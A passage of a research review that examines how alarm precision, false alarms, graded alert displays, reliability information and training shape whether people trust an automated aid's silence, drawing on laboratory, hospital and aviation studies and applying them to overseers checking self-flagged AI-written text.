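In the two remaining groups, the researchers fixed the precision of red cues at 90% and made green cues correct 75% or 95% of the time. Participants in both groups clearly complied with the red cues, with no significant difference between the groups, so the accuracy of green cues did not detectably affect how people responded to alarms. The precision of red cues, however, did affect how people responded to green cues. Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that fairly high precision seems to be a precondition for reliance.

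This is the most direct laboratory evidence that precise flags lead people to treat silence as an all-clear. It does not show that people trusted silence too much. A green cue that is right 90% of the time lowers the odds of a target from even to 1 to 9. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best threshold then rises by

ln(9) / *d′*

where *d′* is the person's own ability to tell images with a target from those without. After some practice, participants had an unaided *d′* of roughly 1.2 to 1.4, so ideal reliance would have been about 1.6 to 1.8. People in the group with 75% precision, whose measured reliance was close to zero, were ignoring a valuable cue.

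Participants also made too little use of the better cues. In the groups where one type of cue was 95% correct, copying the cues and ignoring the images would have given a *d′* of about 3.0. Participants, who had both the images and the cues, reached about 2.3. In the groups where one type was only 75% correct, copying would have given 1.9, but practiced participants scored about 1.5, hardly better than without cues. Higher precision moved people closer to the ideal response to silence. It is not known whether even higher precision, or less reliable silence, would make them overshoot it.

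### How far the result can be trusted

The experiment compared only two levels of precision, 75% and 95%, and had only 30 participants. Reliance might begin suddenly somewhere between these levels or increase gradually across the whole range. Each group had only 15 people, so there could also have been modest reliance even where the result was not distinguishable from zero.

Response times suggest that people with the less precise alarms may have relied on green cues a little. In a fuller analysis of the experiment published in 2014, the team calculated how much faster people correctly reported that there was no target after a green cue than they made correct decisions without cues. The score was 0.94 at 95% precision and 0.42 at 75%. The researchers described the lower score as practically no reliance, but its standard error was 0.16, so it was more than two and a half standard errors above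 zero. Practice could also explain the faster responses, because each set of images with cues came after a set without them.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Green cues did not make them more confident, and precision did not change this. The team concluded that confidence ratings may be a poor measure of reliance, which is plausible since many other things influence them. Still, two of the three measures support the effect of precision. An overseer who starts to rely on the absence of an alarm may not feel any more certain.

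The alarm system in the group with 95% precision was also better overall. To raise precision while keeping the base rate and the NPV constant, the researchers had to increase the system's sensitivity (*d′*) from 1.93 to 3.03. Its false alarm rate fell from about 31% to 5%, and its cues were right on roughly 92% of images instead of 81%. Participants may have responded to this overall accuracy rather than to precision itself.

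In the groups with fixed precision, the two systems differed in sensitivity by the same amount, yet compliance did not change significantly. It probably would have risen if people had simply trusted the better system more. But these groups were just as small, and the team cautions that its sample could not rule out an effect of the NPV on compliance.

The largest difference between these experiments and AI-written text is that the experiments showed an explicit green cue, which an unmarked paragraph lacks. Readers may therefore rely less on a missing flag than participants relied on the green cue. But participants soon learned whether each cue was right, whereas errors that readers never discover cannot reduce their trust, so their reliance could last longer.

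### Whether false alarms weaken trust in silence

If compliance and reliance were fully independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006) provided early evidence from simulated drone flights, in which pilots searched for targets while an aid warned them of failures on a set of gauges. Misses affected only reliance, while false alarms appeared to affect both. However, the measure of the pilots' other work was not sensitive enough to give a firm answer.

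Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where people looked in a similar simulation. When the aid often missed failures, people looked less at the surveillance task, and when it gave many false alarms, they were slower to look at the gauges after an alert. This pattern fits the view that compliance and reliance are independent. However, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, cite the same experiment as possible evidence against that view, because frequent false alarms also drew attention toward the gauges. Overlapping groups of authors interpreted the same data differently, so the eye movements only weakly support either view.

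Dixon and colleagues therefore ran a stronger test, published in a 2007 journal article. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in position and watch a gauge for failures. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with imperfect aids knew which kind of mistake to expect.

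The false alarms made the students slower and less accurate at detecting failures, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. The students' joystick performance while the aid was silent was also worse than with the perfect aid, and even worse than with no aid. The researchers took this as evidence that the students were watching the gauge when they did not need to. This aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Misses, by contrast, did not slow the response to true alarms.

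These students might also have watched a silent gauge to prepare for the next alarm. Their aid sounded an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, usually within the first 12 seconds, and each alarm had a nearly even chance of being false. Looking at the gauge beforehand would help a student judge the alarm. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the students' decisions after an alarm were slower, not faster. Slower decisions do not rule it out, because people can prepare for a difficult judgment and still take a long time over it. The experiment shows that false alarms can draw attention to items without a warning, but not necessarily that this happens because people doubt the aid's silence.

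Other experiments also found that the two kinds of trust influence each other. Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid whose reliability ranged from 55% to 100%. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. Rice and McCarley (2011) found that false alarms affected both responses but misses affected only reliance.

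Rice and McCarley proposed that false alarms have wider effects because people notice them more easily. A false alarm interrupts people, and those who investigate it soon find nothing wrong, whereas a miss may go undetected. The one-sided pattern weakened when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages, which supports this explanation.

The explanation fits the digit experiment less well, because participants saw a colored cue for every image and got feedback on both kinds of mistake, so misses were no less visible than false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to alarms, or that they are especially afraid of missing a problem. If they have this fear, anything that lowers their trust in the system would make them stop relying on it when it raises no alarm.

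One piece of support for this fear is weaker than it appears. Schuler describes an earlier study by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which lowering precision from 90% to 70% reduced compliance by about 25%, and lowering the NPV from 98% to 93% reduced reliance by a similar amount. People who judged reliability by how often it failed them would react about equally to both changes, because the share of alarms that were wrong tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong grew three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. People seem far more sensitive to misses when the changes are measured in percentage points, as 20 and 5.

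In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer changed the apparent stakes of a task to test whether fear of a miss matters. They told some of the 72 students that the digit task represented cancer screening, and others that it represented classifying two types of tissue. Students could give up two points to see the image again before answering. In two of the conditions, the systems' "no target" cues were correct 80% of the time, and their alarms were correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

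Students with the less precise alarms often rechecked images after both kinds of cue in the cancer version, but did so much less in the tissue version. This fits the idea that false alarms undermine trust in silence mainly when a miss seems serious. The researchers advise caution because, although the stakes mattered most for the system prone to false alarms, the statistics did not confirm that this effect differed between the two kinds of cue. Students whose cues were equally reliable also rechecked "no target" cues more often than the other kind, even in the tissue version, so a general reluctance to miss the digit may explain part of the pattern.

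Lower precision does not always make an aid less useful. Schuler describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task. The pilots performed better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often. When an aid rarely misses a problem, people have good reason to trust that nothing is wrong when it is silent, and this can outweigh the annoyance of its false alarms.

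Full independence is therefore hard to defend, but the effect of precision on reliance varies with the task. The effect was clearest when silence was equally reliable at both levels of precision and feedback was immediate. If a developer makes an AI's flagging stricter, so that it raises fewer false flags but leaves more errors unmarked, the developer may unintentionally lead overseers to check unmarked text less just as it becomes less reliable. Two of these experiments compared an aid prone to false alarms with one prone to misses at the same base rate, and people with the miss-prone aid did not simply trust its silence. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, these participants caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed, and in Wiczorek and Meyer's, they rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues. But Dixon and colleagues had told their students to expect misses, and a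 developer who makes flags stricter may not tell overseers that more errors now go unmarked.

### The 70% figure

A reliability of about 70% is often cited as the point at which an imperfect automated aid becomes useful. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who used 35 data points from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without an aid. They fitted a line relating the benefit of the aid to its reliability, which explained 41% of the variation. The line crossed zero at about 70%, so on average aids improved performance above that level, and people did better alone below it.

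Reliability here means the share of all the aid's verdicts, both alarms and silences, that are correct. It is a poor guide to how far silence alone can be trusted. In the chemical plant experiments, the system with 10% precision was right about 61% of the time overall, but 98% of its green lights were correct. The system with 90% precision was right about 76% of the time, but only 41% of its green lights were correct. An overseer who used the supposed 70% threshold to decide when to trust silence would have trusted the wrong system.

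The figure is even less informative when errors are rare. If 10% of the items in a document are wrong, an AI that never flags anything still classifies 90% of them correctly. Its reliability would be well above 70%, although the lack of a flag would give no information about which items were wrong.

The synthesis also measured whether people benefited from aids, not whether they stopped checking. The two can differ. Wickens and Colcombe write that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even if they would do better to ignore it. The reliability at which an aid starts to help must also depend on how well people perform alone, since an expert gains less from a mediocre aid than a beginner does.

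Schuler analyzed how people responded to alarms and silences in 22 studies where participants did an aided task and another task at the same time. For every 10-point increase in precision, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point increase in negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. Checking became less common as either value increased. Accepting was more common than checking above a precision of about 70% for alarms and an NPV of about 60% for silences.

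Schuler notes that the crossing points are close to the earlier 70%, but the two measures differ. The crossing point for alarms is the precision at which people begin to follow most alarms without checking, while the 70% is the overall reliability at which an aid begins to help. The crossing point for silence is based on the reliability of silence itself, so it doesn't show how precise flags must be before people trust unmarked items. The evidence on checking is also thin, with three articles for alarms and two for silence. In the two articles that reported checking across both alarms and silence, overall reliability did not predict how often people checked.

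Schuler then tested 125 students in a simulated drone mission. They kept a moving target in position while an automated aid reported whether a set of photographs showed a threat. They could open the photographs to check, but then lost sight of the target. Nobody told them in advance how reliable the aid was, though they got feedback after each of the 100 trials. As in the chemical plant, the aid caught 80% of threats and gave a false alarm on 40% of trials without a threat, and the share of trials with a threat varied between groups.

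| Precision | NPV | Overall reliability | Silences accepted unchecked, first 25 trials | Silences accepted unchecked, last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 96% | 62% | 47% | 66% |
| 33% | 92% | 64% | 42% | 62% |
| 46% | 87% | 66% | 17% | 33% |
| 57% | 82% | 68% | 45% | 61% |
| 67% | 75% | 70% | 29% | 40% |

Although no aid was more than 70% reliable overall, participants accepted many silences unchecked, and in every group they accepted more as the experiment went on. How often they did so did not closely follow precision or NPV, partly because individuals differed greatly within each group. Still, people came to rely on silence even when alarms were imprecise. With only 18% of alarms correct, they accepted two-thirds of silences unchecked by the end of the experiment.

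Learning to rely on the alarm's silence was sensible under this experiment's scoring. Schuler estimated that participants lost about 4 points in the tracking task when they opened the photographs, while a correct answer about a threat earned at most 5. Even in the group where a threat was present in a quarter of the cases where the alarm stayed silent, a check gained no more than about 1.25 points on average, before subtracting that loss. If participants had lost 50 points for each missed threat, checking would have raised average scores in four of the five groups, and the same growth in reliance would have been a mistake in those groups.

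## Alarm displays that show how likely a problem is

A two-state alarm has a single threshold, so its designer must choose between many false alarms and many missed problems. A likelihood alarm display has two or more thresholds and uses a different signal for each range of likelihood. A red light might mean that a problem is probable, an amber light that one is possible, and no light that the detector detected few signs of one. A writing tool that colors doubtful words in two shades applies the same idea to text.

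### How the levels divide the errors

The detector in the earlier example has a *d′* of 2 and checks 1,000 items, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 50 errors and 20 sound items with its threshold at 2, and 84 errors and 143 sound items with its threshold at 1. A three-level display uses both thresholds, marking items scoring above 2 in red and those between 1 and 2 in amber.

| Band | Wrong items | Sound items | Share of the band that is wrong |
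|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Amber | 34 | 123 | 22% |
| Unmarked | 16 | 757 | 2.1% |

The unmarked band still contains 16 errors. Adding levels above the lowest threshold would not catch any of them, because the new levels would only sort items that are already marked. To catch them, the developer would have to lower that threshold or build a better detector.

Whether the unmarked items become more trustworthy depends on which display the new one replaces. If the old display had only the strict threshold, 5.4% of its unmarked items were wrong, and the amber band now marks 34 of those errors. If the old display had only the lenient threshold, the unmarked items are the same 773 as before and are no more trustworthy.

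Sorting the flags still helps an overseer decide what to check first. If a check costs $5 and finds half of the errors, checking a red item is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $14. The threshold rises to about $46 for an amber item and about $490 for an unmarked one. But an overseer who ignores amber marks leaves 50 errors unexamined, as many as with the strict two-state alarm.

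### The first likelihood displays

The idea dates from an experiment that Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz published in 1988 as *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers and deciding whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system showed how likely a signal was, using either colors or synthetic speech. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes the system's four levels as white for silence, green for a possible signal, yellow for a likely one and magenta for an urgent one.

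The likelihood display improved decisions about the numbers when tracking was difficult, but people tracked no better than with a two-state alarm. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily demanding more of it. However, only four people took part. The results also cover the monitoring task as a whole, so they do not show how people treated the white level.

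### Two, three and four levels

Later experiments used larger groups. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared displays with two, three and four levels in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Each of 44 students used one of the displays to judge 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, while also ordering chemicals. They could not check a container before deciding whether to repair it. They had practiced with feedback and knew the true precision of each signal.

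All three displays used the same detector and the same lowest threshold, so each gave 68 alerts and 32 green lights. They differed only in how they divided the alerts.

| Display | Signal | Number of signals | Share that were correct | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
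| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

People with the two-level display ignored almost half of its alarms. With more levels, they responded to every red alarm and ignored most of the weakest ones. The total number of responses fell from 38 to 28 or 29, but this difference was not statistically significant. They made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four.

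The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of faulty containers that people let through did not differ significantly. The average response rates imply that people let through roughly 14 of the 30 faults when the display had two levels, 13 when it had three and 10 when it had four. Only about one of those faults had a green light, and most of the rest had an alert that people chose to ignore.

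The researchers counted responses to alerts but did not report responses to green lights. Their results still suggest that people can treat a weak warning as if it were no warning. People whose display had four levels responded to only one of the 34 yellow warnings, even though a container with a yellow warning was about six times as likely to be faulty as one with a green light. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that participants may have reduced the four levels to two by grouping yellow with green and amber with red.

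If so, a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. The laboratory later tested this with 60 students, adding a two-state alarm whose threshold matched the middle threshold of the four-level display. Ten of the 14 people who used the four-level display ignored most of its weakest warnings. The strict alarm gave the best results. Its users responded to nearly all of its alarms and almost none of its green lights, and they let through fewer faults than people with any other display, even though the alarm itself missed more.

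This experiment did record what people did after a green light. Users of the strict alarm treated the light as clearance, which was sensible because they had no other information about the container. An overseer reviewing a document can reread an unmarked paragraph or look up a source, so a strict threshold may not have the same advantage there.

### When people can check

In an earlier experiment on checking, which Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk describe in part, Wiczorek and Manzey compared a two-level display with a three-level one that had the same lowest threshold. The experiment had 60 participants. When people had no way to check, they responded to about 70% of the two-level display's alarms. With the three-level display, they responded to 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings.

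Other participants could open data that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Those with the two-level display checked 92% of alarms. Those with the three-level display checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and they followed most of the other alarms without checking. They also completed more chemical orders and rated their system as more trustworthy than the two-level group did. The researchers measured checking only after alarms and warnings, and the trust ratings were for the whole system, so it is unclear whether people with the three-level display trusted its green lights more.

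The benefit of likelihood alarms may depend on how easy it is to check for a problem. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) made checking harder and found that likelihood alarms had no advantage over two-state alarms. Changing the proportions of the different alerts also did not affect performance. AI-written text is usually slow to check, so these results are a reason to doubt that graded flags alone would save overseers much work.

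### Pilots with a traffic alert

Colcombe's own four experiments found little benefit from graded alerts. In each, 12 pilots did a second task while watching a cockpit display for aircraft that would pass too close to their own. In the first two experiments, the second task was keeping a drifting cursor on target. An alert with either two or three levels warned of these conflicts, and the pilots could always see the aircraft on the display.

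Colcombe expected the middle level to let pilots finish what they were doing before looking at a less urgent warning. Pilots responded to it more slowly. In the second experiment, they took about 12.9 seconds to respond to conflicts with a middle-level alert, compared with 9.8 seconds when a two-state alert signaled the same conflicts. But their tracking was no better during the delay. In the third and fourth experiments, where the second task was mental arithmetic, three-level alerts slowed responses overall without improving the arithmetic.

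The second experiment also had a lower alert threshold than the first. For every 80 aircraft, the two-state alert's misses fell from 10 to 4 and its false alarms rose from 10 to 16. Colcombe hoped that the three-level alert would reduce the cost of the extra false alarms. Instead, the lower threshold slowed responses mainly when pilots had three levels, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Tracking improved at the lower threshold with both kinds of alert. (The dissertation's abstract reports worse tracking with more false alarms, but the average tracking error in the results fell from about 274 to 245.)

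These appear to be the same experiments that Wickens and Colcombe later published, so the two reports do not count as independent evidence. The design was also unfavorable to likelihood alerts because pilots could judge each conflict for themselves. Colcombe thinks graded alerts might help more when people can't inspect the underlying data or when the decision is harder. The alert levels also depended on how close the other aircraft would come, which is closer to a measure of how severe a conflict would be than of how likely it was.

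### What a middle level does to silence

A "possible problem" level could raise or lower trust in unmarked items. An overseer might reason that the AI marks even its slight doubts, so anything without a mark must be safe. Or frequent "possible problem" marks might remind the overseer that the AI is often unsure, so the overseer reads everything more carefully.

Colcombe's experiments provide the closest data because they measured how quickly pilots found conflicts that the alert missed. In the first experiment, pilots whose alerts had three levels found missed conflicts more slowly than flagged ones, while pilots whose alerts had two levels found missed conflicts faster than flagged ones. This fits the idea that a middle level makes silence more reassuring. In the second experiment, both patterns reversed, which fits the idea that a middle level acts as a reminder.

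Pilots responded especially slowly to middle-level alerts in the second experiment, which may be a simpler explanation for the reversal. Those slow responses would raise the average time for flagged conflicts, so pilots could seem quick to find conflicts the alerts missed even if they watched the unmarked aircraft no more closely. The times also cover only the conflicts that pilots found, and no pilots worked without alerts, so the data do not show whether either display made pilots check less than they would have without alerts.

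None of these experiments tested whether adding a middle level changes how often people check the same unmarked items. A clearer test would keep the unmarked items equally reliable and vary only whether the marked ones came in one level or two. The chemical plant displays met the first condition, since all three had the same green lights. But people could not check them, and about 97% were correct, so almost everyone had reason to accept them.

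The better-supported risk is that people start to ignore the weakest warning. If an AI marks many passages in pale yellow and few of them are wrong, overseers may soon read those passages as they read unmarked text. Any errors in them would go uncorrected, even though the developer could truthfully count them as flagged.

### Telling people how reliable the system is

A developer can also tell people how often the system is right. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested three ways of doing this with a two-state alarm and directly measured what people did while it was silent. Sixty University of Michigan students did a drone simulation much like Schuler's. A detector warned of threats, and the students had to leave a tracking task to open the photographs and check.

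One group learned the overall share of the detector's verdicts that were correct. Another learned the share of its alarms that were correct (precision) and the share of its silences that were correct (negative predictive value, or NPV). A third learned its hit rate, the share of threats it flagged, and its correct rejection rate, the share of threat-free cases in which it stayed silent. Everyone did 50 trials with a less accurate detector and 50 with a more accurate one, in varying order, and got feedback after each trial.

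| | Less accurate detector | More accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 74% | 90% |
| Alarms correct (precision) | 54% | 78% |
| Silences correct (NPV) | 92% | 97% |
| Threats detected (hit rate) | 87% | 93% |
| **Silences accepted unchecked by people who learned:** | | |
| the overall share | 47% | 80% |
| the predictive values | 84% | 91% |
| the hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% |

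Among people using the same, less accurate detector, those who knew its predictive values accepted its silence more than twice as often as those who knew its hit and correct rejection rates. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed its alarms without checking or in how much they said they trusted it.

People cannot work out from an 87% hit rate how often a threat is present when the alarm is silent unless they also know how common threats are, which the researchers did not tell them. A threat was present in only about 8% of the cases where the alarm was silent, so people who did not know this checked more than they needed to. Finding a threat earned at most 5 points, so a check while the alarm was silent gained no more than about 0.4 points on average. In Schuler's simulation, a check lowered the tracking score by about 4 points. People who knew the hit and correct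 rejection rates had lower tracking scores and were no better at detecting threats.

When 92% of silences were correct, the best strategy under this scoring was to accept all of them. Du and colleagues instead treat accepting 92% of them as the ideal, which is probability matching.

The group that knew only the overall share is especially relevant to self-flagging AI. Over 50 trials, the less accurate detector gave 11 false alarms and missed 2 threats, while the more accurate one gave 4 false alarms and missed 1. Seven of the eight errors that the better detector avoided were false alarms. Yet the share of silences that this group accepted was 33 percentage points higher with the better detector, compared with 7 points higher among people who had a separate figure for silence. People without that figure may have assumed that more reliable alarms meant more reliable silence. The experiment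 does not prove this, because silence did become somewhat more reliable and participants could learn that from feedback.

For the AI in the first table, a developer could report that it flags 60% of its errors or that 4.5% of its unflagged items are wrong. The Michigan results suggest that overseers would check unflagged text less after hearing the 4.5% figure. But that figure is accurate only for work with a similar error rate. If the same AI got 30% of items wrong on a harder task, and flagged the same shares of wrong and correct items, about 16% of its unflagged items would be wrong.

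### Letting people experience missed faults

People can also learn about a system's limits by seeing it fail in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared seeing such failures with only being warned about them. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life support system with an aid that raised an alarm when it detected a fault and then proposed a diagnosis. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check the system themselves. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and they learned of the misses through feedback.

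In the main session, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults. When there was no fault and the aid was silent, students who had experienced misses opened system readings about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned. The aid then missed the tenth fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses.

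Experience therefore increased checking when the aid was silent more than a warning did. Whether it restored checking to its normal level is less clear, because no group worked without the aid. The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the time the aid missed another fault later in the session, which 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one miss in the main session as the second had learned from training, although the groups were too small for a precise comparison.

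Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, likewise found that an aid's failures affected people's later behavior more strongly than its correct performance did. In ordinary work, overseers seldom find out that they missed an error the AI left unmarked, so training would have to include documents with known unmarked errors and show overseers afterwards which ones they missed.

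The kind of failure people experience also affects what they check later. The students who had experienced misses did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully than the others, and about three-quarters of all students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people instead saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system any more often while the aid was silent.

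That result differs from the digit experiment, in which less precise alarms made people rely less on the "no target" cue. A wrong diagnosis differs somewhat from a false alarm because the aid misidentifies a real fault. If the wrong-diagnosis result also holds for AI-written text, overseers who catch an AI misdescribing a real error may become more careful with its flags but read the unmarked passages no more closely than before.

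## False alarms in hospitals, air traffic control and weather warning

People in alarm experiments deal with dozens of staged problems in an hour and usually lose a few points for a mistake. Nurses, air traffic controllers and people in the path of a tornado face real emergencies far less often, but a mistake can kill someone. Studies of these settings show how people respond to imperfect alarms when the stakes are high, but include much less about what people do when no alarm sounds.

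### Alarms in intensive care

Monitors beside hospital beds track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the rhythm looks dangerous. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

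Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using the stored heart tracings and other recordings. They found 88.8% were false, so precision was about 11%, close to that of the least precise alarm in the chemical plant experiments. One patient, whose heart signal was faint in most of the tracings, accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

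Precision also varied greatly by type of alarm. About 68% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were true, compared with 33% for a stopped heart and 3% for one type of slow rhythm. A nurse who knew this would have good reason to run to some alarms and not others.

Many true alarms did not call for treatment either. Monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. This count excludes one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Hospital researchers therefore often count "actionable" alarms, those that someone should act on, instead of true ones.

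In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven tracings plainly showed a heartbeat. A monitor that used all seven could have raised fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies, because it would not have needed a stricter threshold.

### How quickly nurses respond

Alarm fatigue became a public issue in 2010, after a patient died at a prestigious American medical center. Drew and colleagues report that the patient's monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

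It is harder to show that false alarms slow nurses down in ordinary work. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward.

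The researchers looked at potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window, and counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives, in minutes, the median times they observed and the times they estimated with a statistical model.

| Earlier nonactionable alarms | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modeled | Ward, median | Ward, modeled |
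|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The modeled times, which people usually cite, rise steadily in both places. On the ward, however, the median response time was shortest for patients with the most earlier alarms. The model gives a long time for this group because some responses were extremely slow, and a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. Nurses who had become generally numb to alarms would probably have been slower in the typical case too. Long waits for a minority of alarms could equally mean that the nurse was busy with another patient or had decided that those alarms didn't matter.

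The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A slower response may also be reasonable. A nurse who has seen a loose sensor set off a patient's alarm 80 times has reason to expect the 81st alarm to be false too, because the alarm's precision for that patient is low.

A larger study by the same group did make adjustments and got a different result. It covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Nurses took a median of 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two. They also responded faster if an earlier alarm had required treatment. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in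 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms.

HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) covers the same study. Its headline suggests the opposite, but the detailed findings it gives are about staffing, experience, whether family was present and how many hours a nurse had already worked. Nurses with at least a year's experience took about twice as long to respond as newer ones, which could reflect years of false alarms or better judgment about which alarms can wait. Bonafide favored the second explanation and told HealthDay that the nurses' "intuition was correct". None of the delays endangered a patient.

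The best-known hospital evidence that recent false alarms slow nurses down therefore comes from the smaller, unadjusted study. Alarm fatigue could still build up over months or years, which neither study could test. Much other research relies on what nurses report about themselves. For example, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital with a 27-item questionnaire. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

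### When the monitor is quiet

All of these hospital studies concern alarms that went off or nurses' feelings about them. In the terms of alarm experiments, they measure compliance, not reliance. The San Francisco researchers judged only alarms that the monitors had raised, so their census gives precision but not recall. The Philadelphia researchers started timing when an alarm sounded. Neither study measured how often nurses checked on patients whose monitors were quiet, or how long patients deteriorated unnoticed when no alarm sounded.

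Studies of attempts to improve how staff handle alarms can also leave out how closely staff watch patients between alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Nurses could have improved on this measure while paying less attention to patients the rest of the time.

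Prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions, and hospitals can track how often doctors override the warnings. The override rate doesn't measure how carefully doctors check prescriptions that trigger no warning. It is also a poor measure of bad decisions, since doctors are right to override a false warning. Experiments in which the software gives no warning about a dangerous prescription test more directly how much doctors rely on it.

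The difference between a true alarm and one that requires treatment matters most when a hospital reduces its alarms. Drew and colleagues calculated that delaying the ventricular tachycardia alarm until an episode had lasted ten seconds would eliminate 85% of the true alarms, all for episodes too short to treat under the guidelines. Waiting 30 seconds would be too long, because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest. Their hospital also silenced the alarms for another rhythm. Those alarms had sounded more than 4,000 times in the month, 95% of them were false, and even the true ones required no treatment.

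Short alarms are common elsewhere too. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Delaying alarms would remove many of these, but more events would then occur while the monitor stayed quiet. If nurses responded faster to the remaining alarms but looked in less often between them, a hospital that measured only response times would see the improvement and miss the drop in checks.

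A monitor may also be quiet because it has stopped checking for abnormal rhythms. Drew and colleagues explain that after prolonged interference, the monitor announces that it is suspending detection of all abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. Staff sometimes disable alarms altogether. For an extreme case outside medicine, Ruskin, Rice and Corvin (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), write that the Deepwater Horizon oil rig operated for a year with its combustible gas alarm inhibited so that false alarms would not disturb the crew at night. They count this among the causes of the 2010 disaster. False alarms can make silence less reliable by leading people to switch the detector off. An overseer who hides an AI's distracting highlights and passes on the document without them creates the same problem for the next reader.

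Even if researchers did find that nurses rely heavily on quiet monitors, the result might not apply to AI-written text. Suppose that an emergency begins in one of every 1,000 hours a patient is on a monitor, that the monitor misses a tenth of emergencies, and that it stays quiet in half of the hours without one. An emergency would then begin in about one of every 5,000 quiet hours. In the first table of AI output, about one in 22 unflagged items was wrong, so it could be careless to treat silence as an all-clear when reviewing documents even if doing so is sensible on the ward.

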